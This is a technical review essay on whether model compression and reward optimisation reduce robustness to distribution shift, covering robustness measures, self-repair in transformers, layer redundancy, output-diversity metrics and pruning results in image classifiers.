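# Does model compression and reward optimisation reduce robustness to distribution shift?

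## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Developers train a machine-learning model on one collection of data and then use it on another. Distribution shift is any difference between the two, such as when a hospital has different equipment, a camera is worse, or users phrase their questions differently. Data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). Models often do worse OOD. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected ten datasets with real-world shifts, on tasks ranging from tumour detection to code completion. On all ten, models trained by standard methods performed substantially worse OOD than ID. However, they chose the datasets because they showed this gap, and they also describe shifts that did not appreciably reduce performance.

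Two common practices, compression and reward optimisation, might make the damage from distribution shift worse. Compression makes a model smaller or reduces the computation needed to run it. Reward optimisation trains a model, usually a language model, to produce outputs that score well on some signal. Both keep what helps on the data used and can discard the rest. What they discard may include redundancy (spare capacity that can stand in for a damaged part) or behavioural diversity (the range of distinct ways a model can act), which would prove useful only when conditions change. It may also include memorised detail and unwanted behaviour, and losing those would help.

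### Four kinds of shift

The simplest kind of distribution shift is corruption of the input. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to photographs from ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset. The corruptions include fog, motion blur and pixelation. They don't change the object in the picture, so the right answer stays the same.

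In another kind of shift, cases that were rare in training become common. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, illustrate this with a training set that has only a handful of red shapes and a test set that has equal numbers of every colour. Average accuracy can hide the problem. On one of Koh and colleagues' satellite-image tasks, a model that labelled land use scored 55.3% on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa, so a user with mostly African images would get accuracy close to the lower figure.

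A new domain is a setting absent from the training data. For example, Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides for tumour detection, has training slides from some hospitals and test slides from another, where staff stain and scan tissue differently.

The last kind of shift changes the link between a cue and the answer. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives the example of a model trained on pictures that mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand. The model can learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal, and it will then label a camel in a meadow as a cow. The grass is a spurious feature, meaning a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere.

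Wiles and colleagues put most of this into one scheme. Let $y$ be the answer, such as an object's shape, and $a$ some other attribute, such as its colour. Then

$$p(y,a) = p(y \mid a)\,p(a).$$

A change in how often rare cases occur is a change in $p(a)$. A new domain is the extreme case, where some value of $a$ had probability zero in training. A broken cue is a change in $p(y \mid a)$. Corruption also fits this framework if blur or fog counts as an attribute.

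The distinction matters because compression could remove the weights relevant to one kind of shift and keep those relevant to another. Weights that serve only rare cases add little to average accuracy, so a method that keeps the weights that raise the average would remove them early. The same method would keep weights that encode a spurious feature, because they add a lot to ID accuracy.

Real shifts also occur together. In iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, the test pictures come from new cameras and the species are unevenly represented. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100,000 image models for *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* and found that combined shifts usually hurt performance more than single ones, although the effect of one hard shift tends to outweigh that of easier ones.

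For language models, the boundary between ID and OOD is harder to draw. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats pretraining data as a mixture of many sources, so many targets are at least partly familiar. It also defines a language-model benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges. By that definition, putting the same question in a new format or using a different scoring rule is a shift. For a model trained with reward optimisation, ID most naturally means the prompts and scoring rule used in that training.

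### What compression and reward training do

Pruning sets to zero the weights that contribute little to a trained network's output, or removes whole parts of the network. Sparsity is the share of weights removed. Quantisation represents a network's numbers less precisely, for instance as 8-bit or 4-bit integers. Developers can round the numbers after training or train with the rounding in place, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that training with the rounding in place can lose much less accuracy. Many pruning and quantisation methods decide what to remove or round by running the model on a small sample of text, called the calibration data.

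Distillation trains a new, smaller model (the student) to imitate the outputs of a large one (the teacher), typically the teacher's probabilities for all possible answers and not only its top choice. Pruning and quantisation instead alter an existing model. Developers often combine the methods, for example by distilling first and then quantising the student.

On the reward side, the starting point is a base model, a language model fresh from pretraining on a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes prompts with example answers and yields a model that reproduces answers of that sort. It involves no reward, but it commonly comes before reward training, so experiments have to keep the effects of the two apart. The main forms of reward optimisation differ in where the signal comes from:

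- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people's judgements of which of two answers is better. A separate reward model learns to predict those judgements, and training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers and trains the language model on them directly, without a separate reward model. The result is a model that favours the preferred kind of answer.
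- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises. The model attempts them, and training makes the attempts that pass the check more probable.

### Three claims

To say that these processes reduce robustness to distribution shift is to make up to three claims:

1. Compression or reward optimisation removes something, whether capacity or variety of behaviour.
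2. What it removes matters under new conditions, so that the model does worse OOD than it would have done otherwise.
3. The OOD loss exceeds the ID loss.

Removing weights, lowering accuracy and reducing robustness to distribution shift are separate effects, and each needs its own evidence. A network could lose half its weights and still give the same answer to every input anyone tries, which would show only that weights were removed. A model could also lose ten points of accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data. It would then be worse under new conditions, but no more so than under familiar ones, and an ordinary test on familiar data would have detected the loss.

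### Three measures of robustness

The simplest measure is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, the share of OOD cases a model gets right. The generalisation gap is in-distribution (ID) accuracy minus OOD accuracy. Effective robustness is a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy we would expect from its ID accuracy, based on how the two are related in ordinary models.

These measures can rank the same two models differently. Suppose model A scores 90% ID and 70% OOD, and model B scores 80% ID and 66% OOD. Suppose also that ordinary models score about 74% OOD when they score 90% ID, and about 60% OOD when they score 80% ID.

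| | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Generalisation gap | Predicted OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 74% | −4 points |
| Model B | 80% | 66% | 14 points | 60% | +6 points |

A is the better choice for use under the new conditions because it gets more cases right, but it has the larger gap and does worse than its ID score would lead one to expect. Whether A or B has the higher effective robustness depends on how much the predicted OOD accuracy rises between 80% and 90% ID accuracy. B's is higher if the prediction rises by more than four points. If it rose less, say from 66% to 68%, A would have an effective robustness of +2 points and B of zero, so A would rank higher despite its larger gap.

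Now let B be a compressed version of A. Compression cost ten points ID and four points OOD. It did harm under new conditions, but less harm than on familiar data, and the gap shrank from 20 points to 14. In general,

$$\text{gap}_{\text{after}} - \text{gap}_{\text{before}} = \text{OOD loss} - \text{ID loss},$$

so the claim that the OOD loss exceeds the ID loss is the same as the claim that the generalisation gap grows.

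Published results contain disagreements of this sort. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared AlexNet, an older image classifier, with ResNet-50, a newer one. ResNet-50 had a lower error on clean images, 23.9% compared with 43.5%, and its error on corrupted images was roughly three quarters of AlexNet's. But it did no better than AlexNet on how much error increased from clean to corrupted images.

### The line behind effective robustness

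The term "effective robustness" comes from Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and plotted each model's accuracy on the standard test against its accuracy on a shifted one. When the shifted test was ImageNetV2, a new set of images collected using the original method, the points for 78 models with ordinary training fell almost exactly on a line.

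To compute the measure, a researcher first collects ID and OOD accuracies for a set of ordinary models. Each accuracy $x$ then goes through the logit function, $\ln x - \ln(1-x)$, as *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) sets out. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a single point of accuracy is harder to gain. A straight line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$ through the transformed points gives the predicted OOD accuracy $\beta(x)$, and the effective robustness $\rho$ of a model $f$ is the distance from the prediction:

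$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x) = a\,\operatorname{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big).$$

A slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.7 give the table's predictions of 74% and 60%. An ordinary model on that line therefore loses about 14 points OOD when its ID accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. If a compressed model does the same, the gap between its ID and OOD accuracy grows from about 16 to 20 points, but its OOD accuracy is no lower than that of an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy.

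*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the finding to more than 3,000 trained models and several further shifts. Changing the model size, training time or amount of training data moved models along the line and rarely off it. The pattern had exceptions. On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy at the new hospital. Adding Gaussian noise to small images also broke the trend.

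Two papers from 2025 give reasons to trust the line less. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that the line persists because most benchmarks leave harmful spurious features intact. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on these features, and the line disappears when those conditions hold. In a companion study, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues search the OOD data for a subset on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all of the roughly 71,000 images and −0.60 over a subset of 55,000.

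A search for subsets where OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises can be expected to find some, but the researchers checked theirs on models not used in the search, and random subsets kept the positive correlation. The share of images in these unusual subsets varies widely between benchmarks. In one that shifts from photographs and paintings to sketches, it was only about 6%. Where such a subset is large, a compressed model could lose ID accuracy and score higher than the original on the subset, while its average accuracy over all the OOD data fell.

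Language models have their own version of the line. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared over 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of a model during training) by their loss, a measure of how little probability a model assigns to the correct text. Loss on general text predicted loss on test tasks along a smooth curve. The pretraining data largely determined where the curve lay, and model size had little or no effect on its position. These were ordinary models, so the curve is a baseline for compressed models but doesn't show where they would fall.

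A model's score on one OOD test may also be a poor guide to its score on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues fine-tuned two families of language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then measured how far each model's scores on seven OOD test sets were above or below those predicted. Between test sets, these differences were positively correlated for some models and negatively correlated for others. The largest model of one family scored 86.0% on one OOD set and 49.7%, no better than guessing, on another. By contrast, Jeon and colleagues had found that methods that helped image classifiers with one shift tended to help with others. The language study covers a single task with at most 128 training examples, but its results are enough to justify using several OOD tests before calling a language model robust.

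### Fair comparisons

The obvious comparison is between the changed model and the original on the same ID and OOD tests. Taori and colleagues call the difference in OOD accuracy relative robustness. They introduced it because effective robustness alone can make a harmful change look good. In one of their video tests, models trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause errors, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Yet the versions built on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate under the shift than the plain ResNet-50. For reward optimisation, the original is the model just before reward training, which is often an SFT model rather than the base model.

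But a developer who needs a model small enough for a phone cannot use the original, so the alternative is an ordinary small model that matches the compressed one in size or in the computation needed to run it. Reducing size doesn't always reduce computation, since a network with half its weights set to zero runs faster only on hardware and software that can skip the zeros.

The two comparisons can give opposite answers. If an original model scores 90% ID and 74% OOD, and its compressed version scores 80% and 63%, the compressed version loses slightly more OOD (11 points) than ID (10 points). But if an ordinary small model scores 80% ID and 60% OOD, the compressed model is still three points better OOD than the small model that would replace it.

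The comparison isolates compression only if the small model also has the same training data as the compressed model. Taori and colleagues found nothing except more diverse data that raised models above the line on several natural shifts, and pretraining data mattered most in the language-model experiments of Mayilvahanan and colleagues. When the training data differ, the choice of ID test also affects the result. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a different image collection, and their effective robustness depends on which of the two supplies the ID test. A distilled student could therefore look more robust than a small model only because the two were trained on different data.

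## How redundancy and diversity are measured

When a compressed model gives nearly the same answers as the original, the parts that compression removed or rounded may have contributed nothing, or other parts of the network may have made up for their loss. A benchmark score can't distinguish these cases, so researchers deliberately damage a component and calculate how much it had been contributing to the output. They then compare that amount with how far the output actually falls, and call the difference repair.

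### Repair inside a language model

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP, a block that processes each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its result to a running total. At the end, the model rescales this total and converts it into a logit, or raw score, for each possible next word. If one word's logit is 1 higher than another's, the model gives it about 2.7 times the probability. Because the results are added together, a researcher can calculate how much any one head contributed directly to a word's logit.

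In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found that later attention heads contribute more when earlier parts of the network are damaged, which they named the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda studied this behaviour further in 2024 under the name self-repair. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a loss the network makes up, tested whether compression triggers the same response, and examined how the result changes with model size.

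Their task is to retrieve a name. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary" and not repeat "John". The score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Retrieval heads find the correct name earlier in the sentence and raise its logit. Copy-suppression heads counteract this by lowering the logit of a name that earlier layers already favour.

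Damage to the retrieval heads then has several effects on the score:

- The deficit, $D$, is the direct contribution that the damaged retrieval heads lose.
- The release, $R$, is how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract, now that there is less to suppress.
- The backup response, $B$, is the net change in what all the other heads and MLPs contribute.
- The rescaling term, $N$, is the change that comes from the model's final rescaling step.
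- The harm, $H$, is the fall in the score.

The harm is the deficit minus everything that offset it:

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

Total repair is therefore $D - H$, or $R + B + N$. This equation is true by definition, because $N$ is whatever the components' contributions leave unexplained, so the experiments can only measure the sizes of the terms. In GPT-2 XL (2019), switching off the ten strongest retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which the backup response contributed 0.51 logits and the release 0.32.

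Compression also produces repair. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads to 4 bits in the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of language models. The heads' direct contribution to the output fell by 1.70 logits, but the output itself fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the network made up about two thirds of the loss. An ordinary benchmark could have detected only the 0.54-logit drop. The calibration was deliberately poor, with the rounding grid stretched to three times its normal range on one side, so these figures show that repair happens but do not indicate how much damage a well-made quantised model would suffer.

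### Less repair in larger models

The Pythia models are useful for comparing sizes because they were all trained on the same data in the same order. Gupta and colleagues took six of them, ranging from 410M to 12B parameters, and switched off retrieval heads until each model's score fell by 0.5 logits. The 410M model recovered to 0.05 logits above its undamaged score, while the 12B model remained 0.38 logits below its own.

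A repeat of the test on 2,000 fresh prompts showed a deficit of roughly 0.8 logits. All figures are in logits, and a negative harm means the score rose.

| Pythia model | Deficit ($D$) | Release ($R$) | Backup ($B$) | Rescaling ($N$) | Harm ($H$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
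| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

The change is more a step between the 1.4B and 2.8B models than a steady decline. Among the small models, recovery comes mostly from release in the 410M model and almost entirely from the backup response in the 1B and 1.4B models.

Release can be large only where there is a lot of suppression. In the undamaged 410M model, the copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot, favouring the right name too strongly in the middle layers and correcting this later, while large models need less correction. They found that in the four smaller models, the right name's lead over the other name peaked before the last layer. But the peak disappeared when they compared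 the right name with the average of all other words, so the evidence for overshooting depends on which comparison is used.

The larger models still have backup heads. When the researchers prevented 34 of these heads in the 12B model from adjusting, the harm rose by about 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the attention heads was only 0.07 logits. Other heads may change in the opposite direction and cancel much of the benefit, but the study did not test this.

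Compression gave similar results. With a more careful choice of rounding grid, the share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in the 410M model to 91% in the 12B model, with some variation in between. In OPT, another model family, it rose from 41% in the 125M model to 98% in the 6.7B model. Pruning gave less regular results, and it can remove heads that would otherwise have compensated. The researchers removed half of the eligible heads. When that half included unusually many retrieval heads, repair shrank with model size but stayed positive. When they chose the heads at random, repair stayed near zero with no clear trend.

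These results count against the assumption that a larger model has more spare capacity and so tolerates damage better. However, they cover only one task, built from 30 sentence templates, in models that are several years old and small by current standards. Each size was represented by one trained model, so some differences could be peculiar to individual models. The quantisation and pruning tests also left the copy-suppression heads intact, which real compression would not do. The undamaged 12B model's average margin for the right name is 4.32 logits, so a loss of 0.38 would seldom change its answer.

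Tolerance of damage to the model is also different from robustness to distribution shift, which changes the inputs. Even the fresh prompts in this study came from the same 30 templates as the earlier ones. A network could compensate fully for damage and still fail under a shift. For example, if an image classifier mistakes a camel in a meadow for a cow because several of its components respond to the grass, removing one won't correct the mistake, since the others still respond to that spurious feature.

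### Redundancy between layers

Another approach looks for redundancy without damaging the model, by comparing the running total after one layer with the running total after a later layer. If the two point in nearly the same direction, the layers in between appear to have done little and look like good candidates for pruning. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two that are unrelated.

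Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, show how this measure can mislead. A diffusion language model starts from masked text and fills in the gaps over several passes, while most language models are autoregressive and write from left to right. They compared LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, with Llama-3.1-8B, an autoregressive model of almost the same design. Llama's early layers differ clearly, and its later ones are more alike. LLaDA's early layers are almost identical, even across a span of more than 15 layers.

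Much of the similarity that makes LLaDA's early layers look largely expendable by this measure comes from a single channel, one of the thousands of numbers that make up the running total. Its value is up to five times the next largest, and it stays high for every word through the first half of the network. Removing this channel reduced accuracy on a small set of school mathematics problems from 83% to 0% and made the model repeat words such as "buy" endlessly. Removing the largest channel in Llama lowered accuracy by four points.

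A simple calculation shows why cosine similarity misses this. Suppose two lists of numbers share one entry of size 5, and the rest of each list has length 1 and points in an unrelated direction. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{5^2}{5^2 + 1^2} = \frac{25}{26} \approx 0.96,$$

although they have only one number in common. A high similarity could therefore mean that the layers do nothing new, or that one large value hides the work they do.

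LLaDA's layers were still more alike than Llama's when the dominant channel was left out of the calculation, and LLaDA tolerated compression much better. Rounding weights to 3 bits reduced its score on the mathematics problems by 1.8%, compared with 64.7% for Llama. With half of all weights removed, pruning the early layers more heavily than the later ones gave LLaDA a result 8.4% better than the reverse, but gave Llama a result 8.4% worse. Conzelmann and colleagues attribute LLaDA's tolerance to the redundancy in its other channels and to a pruning method that happens to protect the dominant one. A single redundancy score would therefore miss either LLaDA's high redundancy or its dependence on one channel.

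To check whether the training method was responsible, the researchers trained two models of 160 million parameters that differed only in training method. The diffusion model learned to fill in masked text, and the autoregressive model learned to write from left to right. The diffusion model again had more similar early layers (0.877 compared with 0.818) and less similar late ones (0.787 compared with 0.829), and it lost less performance when compressed. The dominant channel did not appear at this size, so the evidence for it comes only from LLaDA, the one large diffusion model the researchers knew of that had not started from an autoregressive model's weights. All the scores come from standard benchmarks, and the study did not compare performance on familiar and shifted data.

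A more direct measure of redundancy is prune potential, the share of its weights that a network can lose before its performance drops.

### What counts as diverse output

Behavioural diversity is harder to measure than redundancy, because nobody can list every way a model might act. Researchers mostly measure output diversity instead. They give a model the same prompt several times, sample each word according to the model's probabilities, and compare the answers.

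*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates three meanings of diversity, following research on biodiversity and economics. Variety is the number of different kinds of item in a collection, balance is how evenly the items are spread over those kinds, and disparity is how different the kinds are from each other. If a model suggests ten different Mediterranean beaches for a holiday, its answers have variety but little disparity. If it suggests Norway once and Greece 15 times, its answers lack balance.

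The simplest measures count words. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and the distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. "The cat sat on the mat" has six words, five of them different, so its score for single words is 5/6, or 0.83. These scores measure only variety in wording, so two answers that make the same point in different words can count as diverse.

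Embedding distance gets closer to meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, $e_i$, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, define the diversity of $K$ answers as 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$D_{\text{embedding}} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j).$$

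A value of 0 means all the answers have the same embedding. "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is unsafe" might well score low on this measure because they share a topic and most of their words.

Entailment-based diversity is meant to detect such contradictions. A classifier takes two answers and estimates the probability that one implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The similarity of a pair is the probability of implication minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both orders of the pair, and the diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity. The score is near 0 when all the answers imply each other, near 1 when they are unrelated, and above 1 when contradiction outweighs implication. The classifiers were trained on single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues compare longer answers sentence by sentence, in order. Two answers that make the same points in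 a different order could therefore look more diverse than they are. A high score also doesn't show whether a model is presenting several reasonable opinions or is confused.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure from ecology, where researchers express diversity as an effective number of species. The score is roughly the number of different answers in a set, with reductions for answers that resemble each other and for uneven groups. It starts from a table $K$ that holds the similarity of every pair among $n$ answers, with 1 for identical answers and 0 for wholly different ones. Dividing the table by $n$ and computing its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ gives a set of numbers that sum to 1, like probabilities. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

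$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right).$$

Suppose a model gives four answers that form two identical pairs, and the pairs have nothing in common. Then

$$\frac{K}{4} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, where each ½ is one pair's share of the answers. Their entropy is $\ln 2$, so the Vendi score is 2. This holds only if the two pairs have zero similarity. If the similarity between them is 0.5, the nonzero eigenvalues become 0.75 and 0.25 and the score falls to about 1.75.

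| Four answers | Average pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| Two identical pairs, similarity 0.5 between pairs | 0.33 | 1.75 |
| Three identical, one wholly different | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Two identical pairs, nothing in common | 0.67 | 2 |
| All wholly different | 1 | 4 |

Two of these sets have a Vendi score of 1.75 for different reasons. One has poor disparity because its two kinds of answer are similar, and the other has poor balance. A fall in the score could therefore result from worse disparity or worse balance, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

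Average distance barely responds to new kinds of answer once there are already many. In a large sample split evenly among wholly different kinds, it is about 0.75 for four kinds and 0.875 for eight, while the Vendi score doubles from 4 to 8. Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections in which they changed only variety, balance or disparity. Several measures did better on all three than average distance, which is the most widely used. Graph entropy, which first links the texts into a network, did best overall. But each collection held 10,000 items, so the ranking may not apply to 16 answers from a language model.

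Karouzos and colleagues compute embedding distance and the Vendi score from the same similarities, and they point out that agreement between the two is expected and isn't independent confirmation.

### Pass@k and repeated attempts

For problems with checkable answers, researchers often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

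$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 16 independent attempts (pass@16) is $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or about 0.56.

Pass@k is affected by diversity but doesn't measure it directly. Two models that each get half of their attempts right can have very different pass@16 scores, depending on how much their attempts at the same problem vary. A model that always solves the same half of the problems and never the rest has a pass@16 of 50%, while one with an even chance on each attempt at every problem has a pass@16 of almost 100%. But guessing also raises pass@k. On questions with four options, a model that picks at random would have a pass@16 of 99%. Pass@k is therefore most informative on problems where a lucky guess is unlikely, and pass@1 should be reported alongside it.

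### One prompt or many

All these scores can describe one prompt or a collection of prompts. Diversity for one prompt compares several answers to the same prompt, and researchers usually average it over many prompts. Diversity across prompts compares single answers to many different prompts. The two measures can give different results. A model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt has no diversity for any single prompt, but its answers on tax law and cooking still differ. A model that writes 16 different stories for every prompt, all drawn from the same few plots, would look varied for one prompt but repetitive across prompts.

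The diversity of a model's answers across prompts also depends on the prompts themselves. Almost any model gives varied answers to prompts on a wide range of topics, so comparing models requires giving each the same prompts.

### How length, temperature and sample size distort the scores

Longer text tends to lower the plain distinct n-gram score, because words start to repeat. Suppose a source draws words at random from a vocabulary of 100. A text of 50 words would contain about 39.5 different ones, a score of 0.79. A text of 200 words would contain about 86.6, a score of 0.43, even though the source is exactly as varied as before. The expectation-adjusted version that Karouzos and colleagues use divides the number of different n-grams, $U$, by the number that such random drawing would give:

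$$\text{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^T\right)},$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary size and $T$ the total number of n-grams. Both texts in the example now score about 1. But the correction is slight when the vocabulary is much larger than the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 words of answers, the formula expects about 4,877 different words, so the adjusted score is nearly the same as the plain one. Length can still affect comparisons between short and long answers.

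Temperature is a setting that makes a model's choices more or less random. At a temperature of $t$, each probability is raised to the power $1/t$, and the results are scaled to sum to 1. Suppose a model has three possible answers, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, they become about 78%, 20% and 2%. The effective number of answers, calculated in the same way as the Vendi score, falls from 2.45 to 1.81, although the model hasn't changed. (In practice temperature applies to each word and not to whole answers.)

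A fair comparison uses the same temperature for every model or, better, the same range of temperatures. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 throughout, below the 1.0 recommended for their base model. This keeps conditions equal but may make the base model's outputs look less varied than they would be in normal use.

The number of samples also affects diversity scores. If a model can give only ten different answers, the share of distinct answers is at most 31% in 32 samples and 3% in 320. The Vendi score can't exceed the number of answers in the set, so a score from four answers isn't comparable with a score from 16. Averages over pairs are less sensitive to sample size and settle near a fixed value as samples accumulate.

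### Counting only good answers

Wrong or useless answers distort these measures the most. Random strings of words would score very well on many of them. A model that makes many different mistakes can appear more diverse than one that solves the problem, and training that removes those mistakes can appear to reduce diversity.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore measure diversity among answers that meet a standard of quality. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks, which specify the form of the input but not what the program should do, and sampled 32 programs per task from each model. A program counts as valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns a result. Two programs count as the same if they give identical outputs on all the tests, even if their code differs. The score is the number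 of different valid programs divided by 32.

For creative writing, a language model judged both quality and similarity. Each pair of stories contributes its difference multiplied by the quality of both stories, so two very different but incoherent stories add little. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B and for Tulu 3 models, which other developers made by training it further. All scores are out of 100. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

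| Model | Quality | Diversity ignoring quality | Diversity weighted by quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| After SFT | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| After SFT and DPO | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| After SFT, DPO and PPO | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |

The base model is by far the most diverse if quality is ignored, but it has the lowest quality-weighted diversity, with about half the score of the others. Across all their models, Shypula and colleagues report that preference-trained models (those trained with DPO or reinforcement learning) also had more quality-weighted diversity than SFT models. In this family, however, the whole gain came from SFT, and later training improved quality while the stories became more alike.

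In the programming results, preference-trained models produced more duplicates than SFT models did among valid programs alone. But they also produced so many more valid programs that the number of different valid ones was higher overall. A quality-weighted score can therefore rise while the good answers become more similar, and reporting only that score would hide the increased similarity.

Karouzos and colleagues separate the two effects by computing embedding distance over all answers and again over only the correct ones. Any fall in diversity that remains among correct answers is real narrowing, and the rest comes from the model making fewer mistakes. In their tests on Olmo 3 models, narrowing accounted for under 10% to 83% of the fall, depending on the task. The method needs at least two correct answers per problem, so it leaves out problems a model rarely solves. A weak model and a strong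 one may therefore be compared on different sets of problems.

A model can give varied and mostly correct answers without being robust to distribution shift. It could describe a photograph of a camel in a meadow in 16 different wordings that all call the animal a cow, because each relies on the grass. Conversely, a model with no output diversity could be robust, giving the same correct answer however the question is phrased and whatever the background. A high pass@k is also of limited use to someone who can't check the answers. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, 16 attempts will include a correct answer more often than not, but a person who picks one at random will be right only 5% of the time. For diversity to help under new conditions, some answers must rely on cues that still work there, and the user needs a way to identify those answers.

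## Pruning in image classifiers

Many image classifiers can lose most of their weights with little effect on ordinary test accuracy. In experiments from 2019 to 2024, some pruned networks did worse on altered images than their unpruned versions, and others did better. The networks were small by current standards, and nearly all were convolutional, meaning they scan an image with small pattern detectors called filters.

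### How magnitude pruning works

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least to the output. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Train the full network.
2. Rank its weights by absolute value, so that −0.8 ranks above 0.1.
3. Set the lowest-ranked weights to zero.
4. Retrain the remaining weights to recover lost accuracy.

Researchers can repeat steps 2 to 4. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, ten rounds leave $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of the original weights, which is a sparsity of 89%. One-shot pruning is quicker because it removes all the unwanted weights in a single round and then retrains the network briefly. Gradual magnitude pruning removes weights in small steps during the first training run. Filter pruning removes whole filters, which speeds up a network even on ordinary hardware.

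Lottery-ticket methods take their name from a hypothesis that Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018. They suggested that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could reach similar accuracy if it trained alone from its early weights. The methods differ in what happens to the surviving weights:

- Weight rewinding returns them to their values from early in training, and then trains them again.
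- Learning rate rewinding keeps their trained values but restarts the learning rate schedule, which sets how large the training steps are. The steps become large again and then shrink.
- Edge-popup and biprop never train the weights. They start from random weights and use the training data to search for a subset that already classifies well.

### Which predictions change

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for effects of compression that average accuracy does not show. They applied gradual magnitude pruning to ResNet-50 on ImageNet and trained 30 networks at each sparsity level. They also rounded the weights of trained networks to 16 or 8 bits.

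| Compression | Accuracy | Classes with a significant change (of 1,000) | Pruning-identified exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
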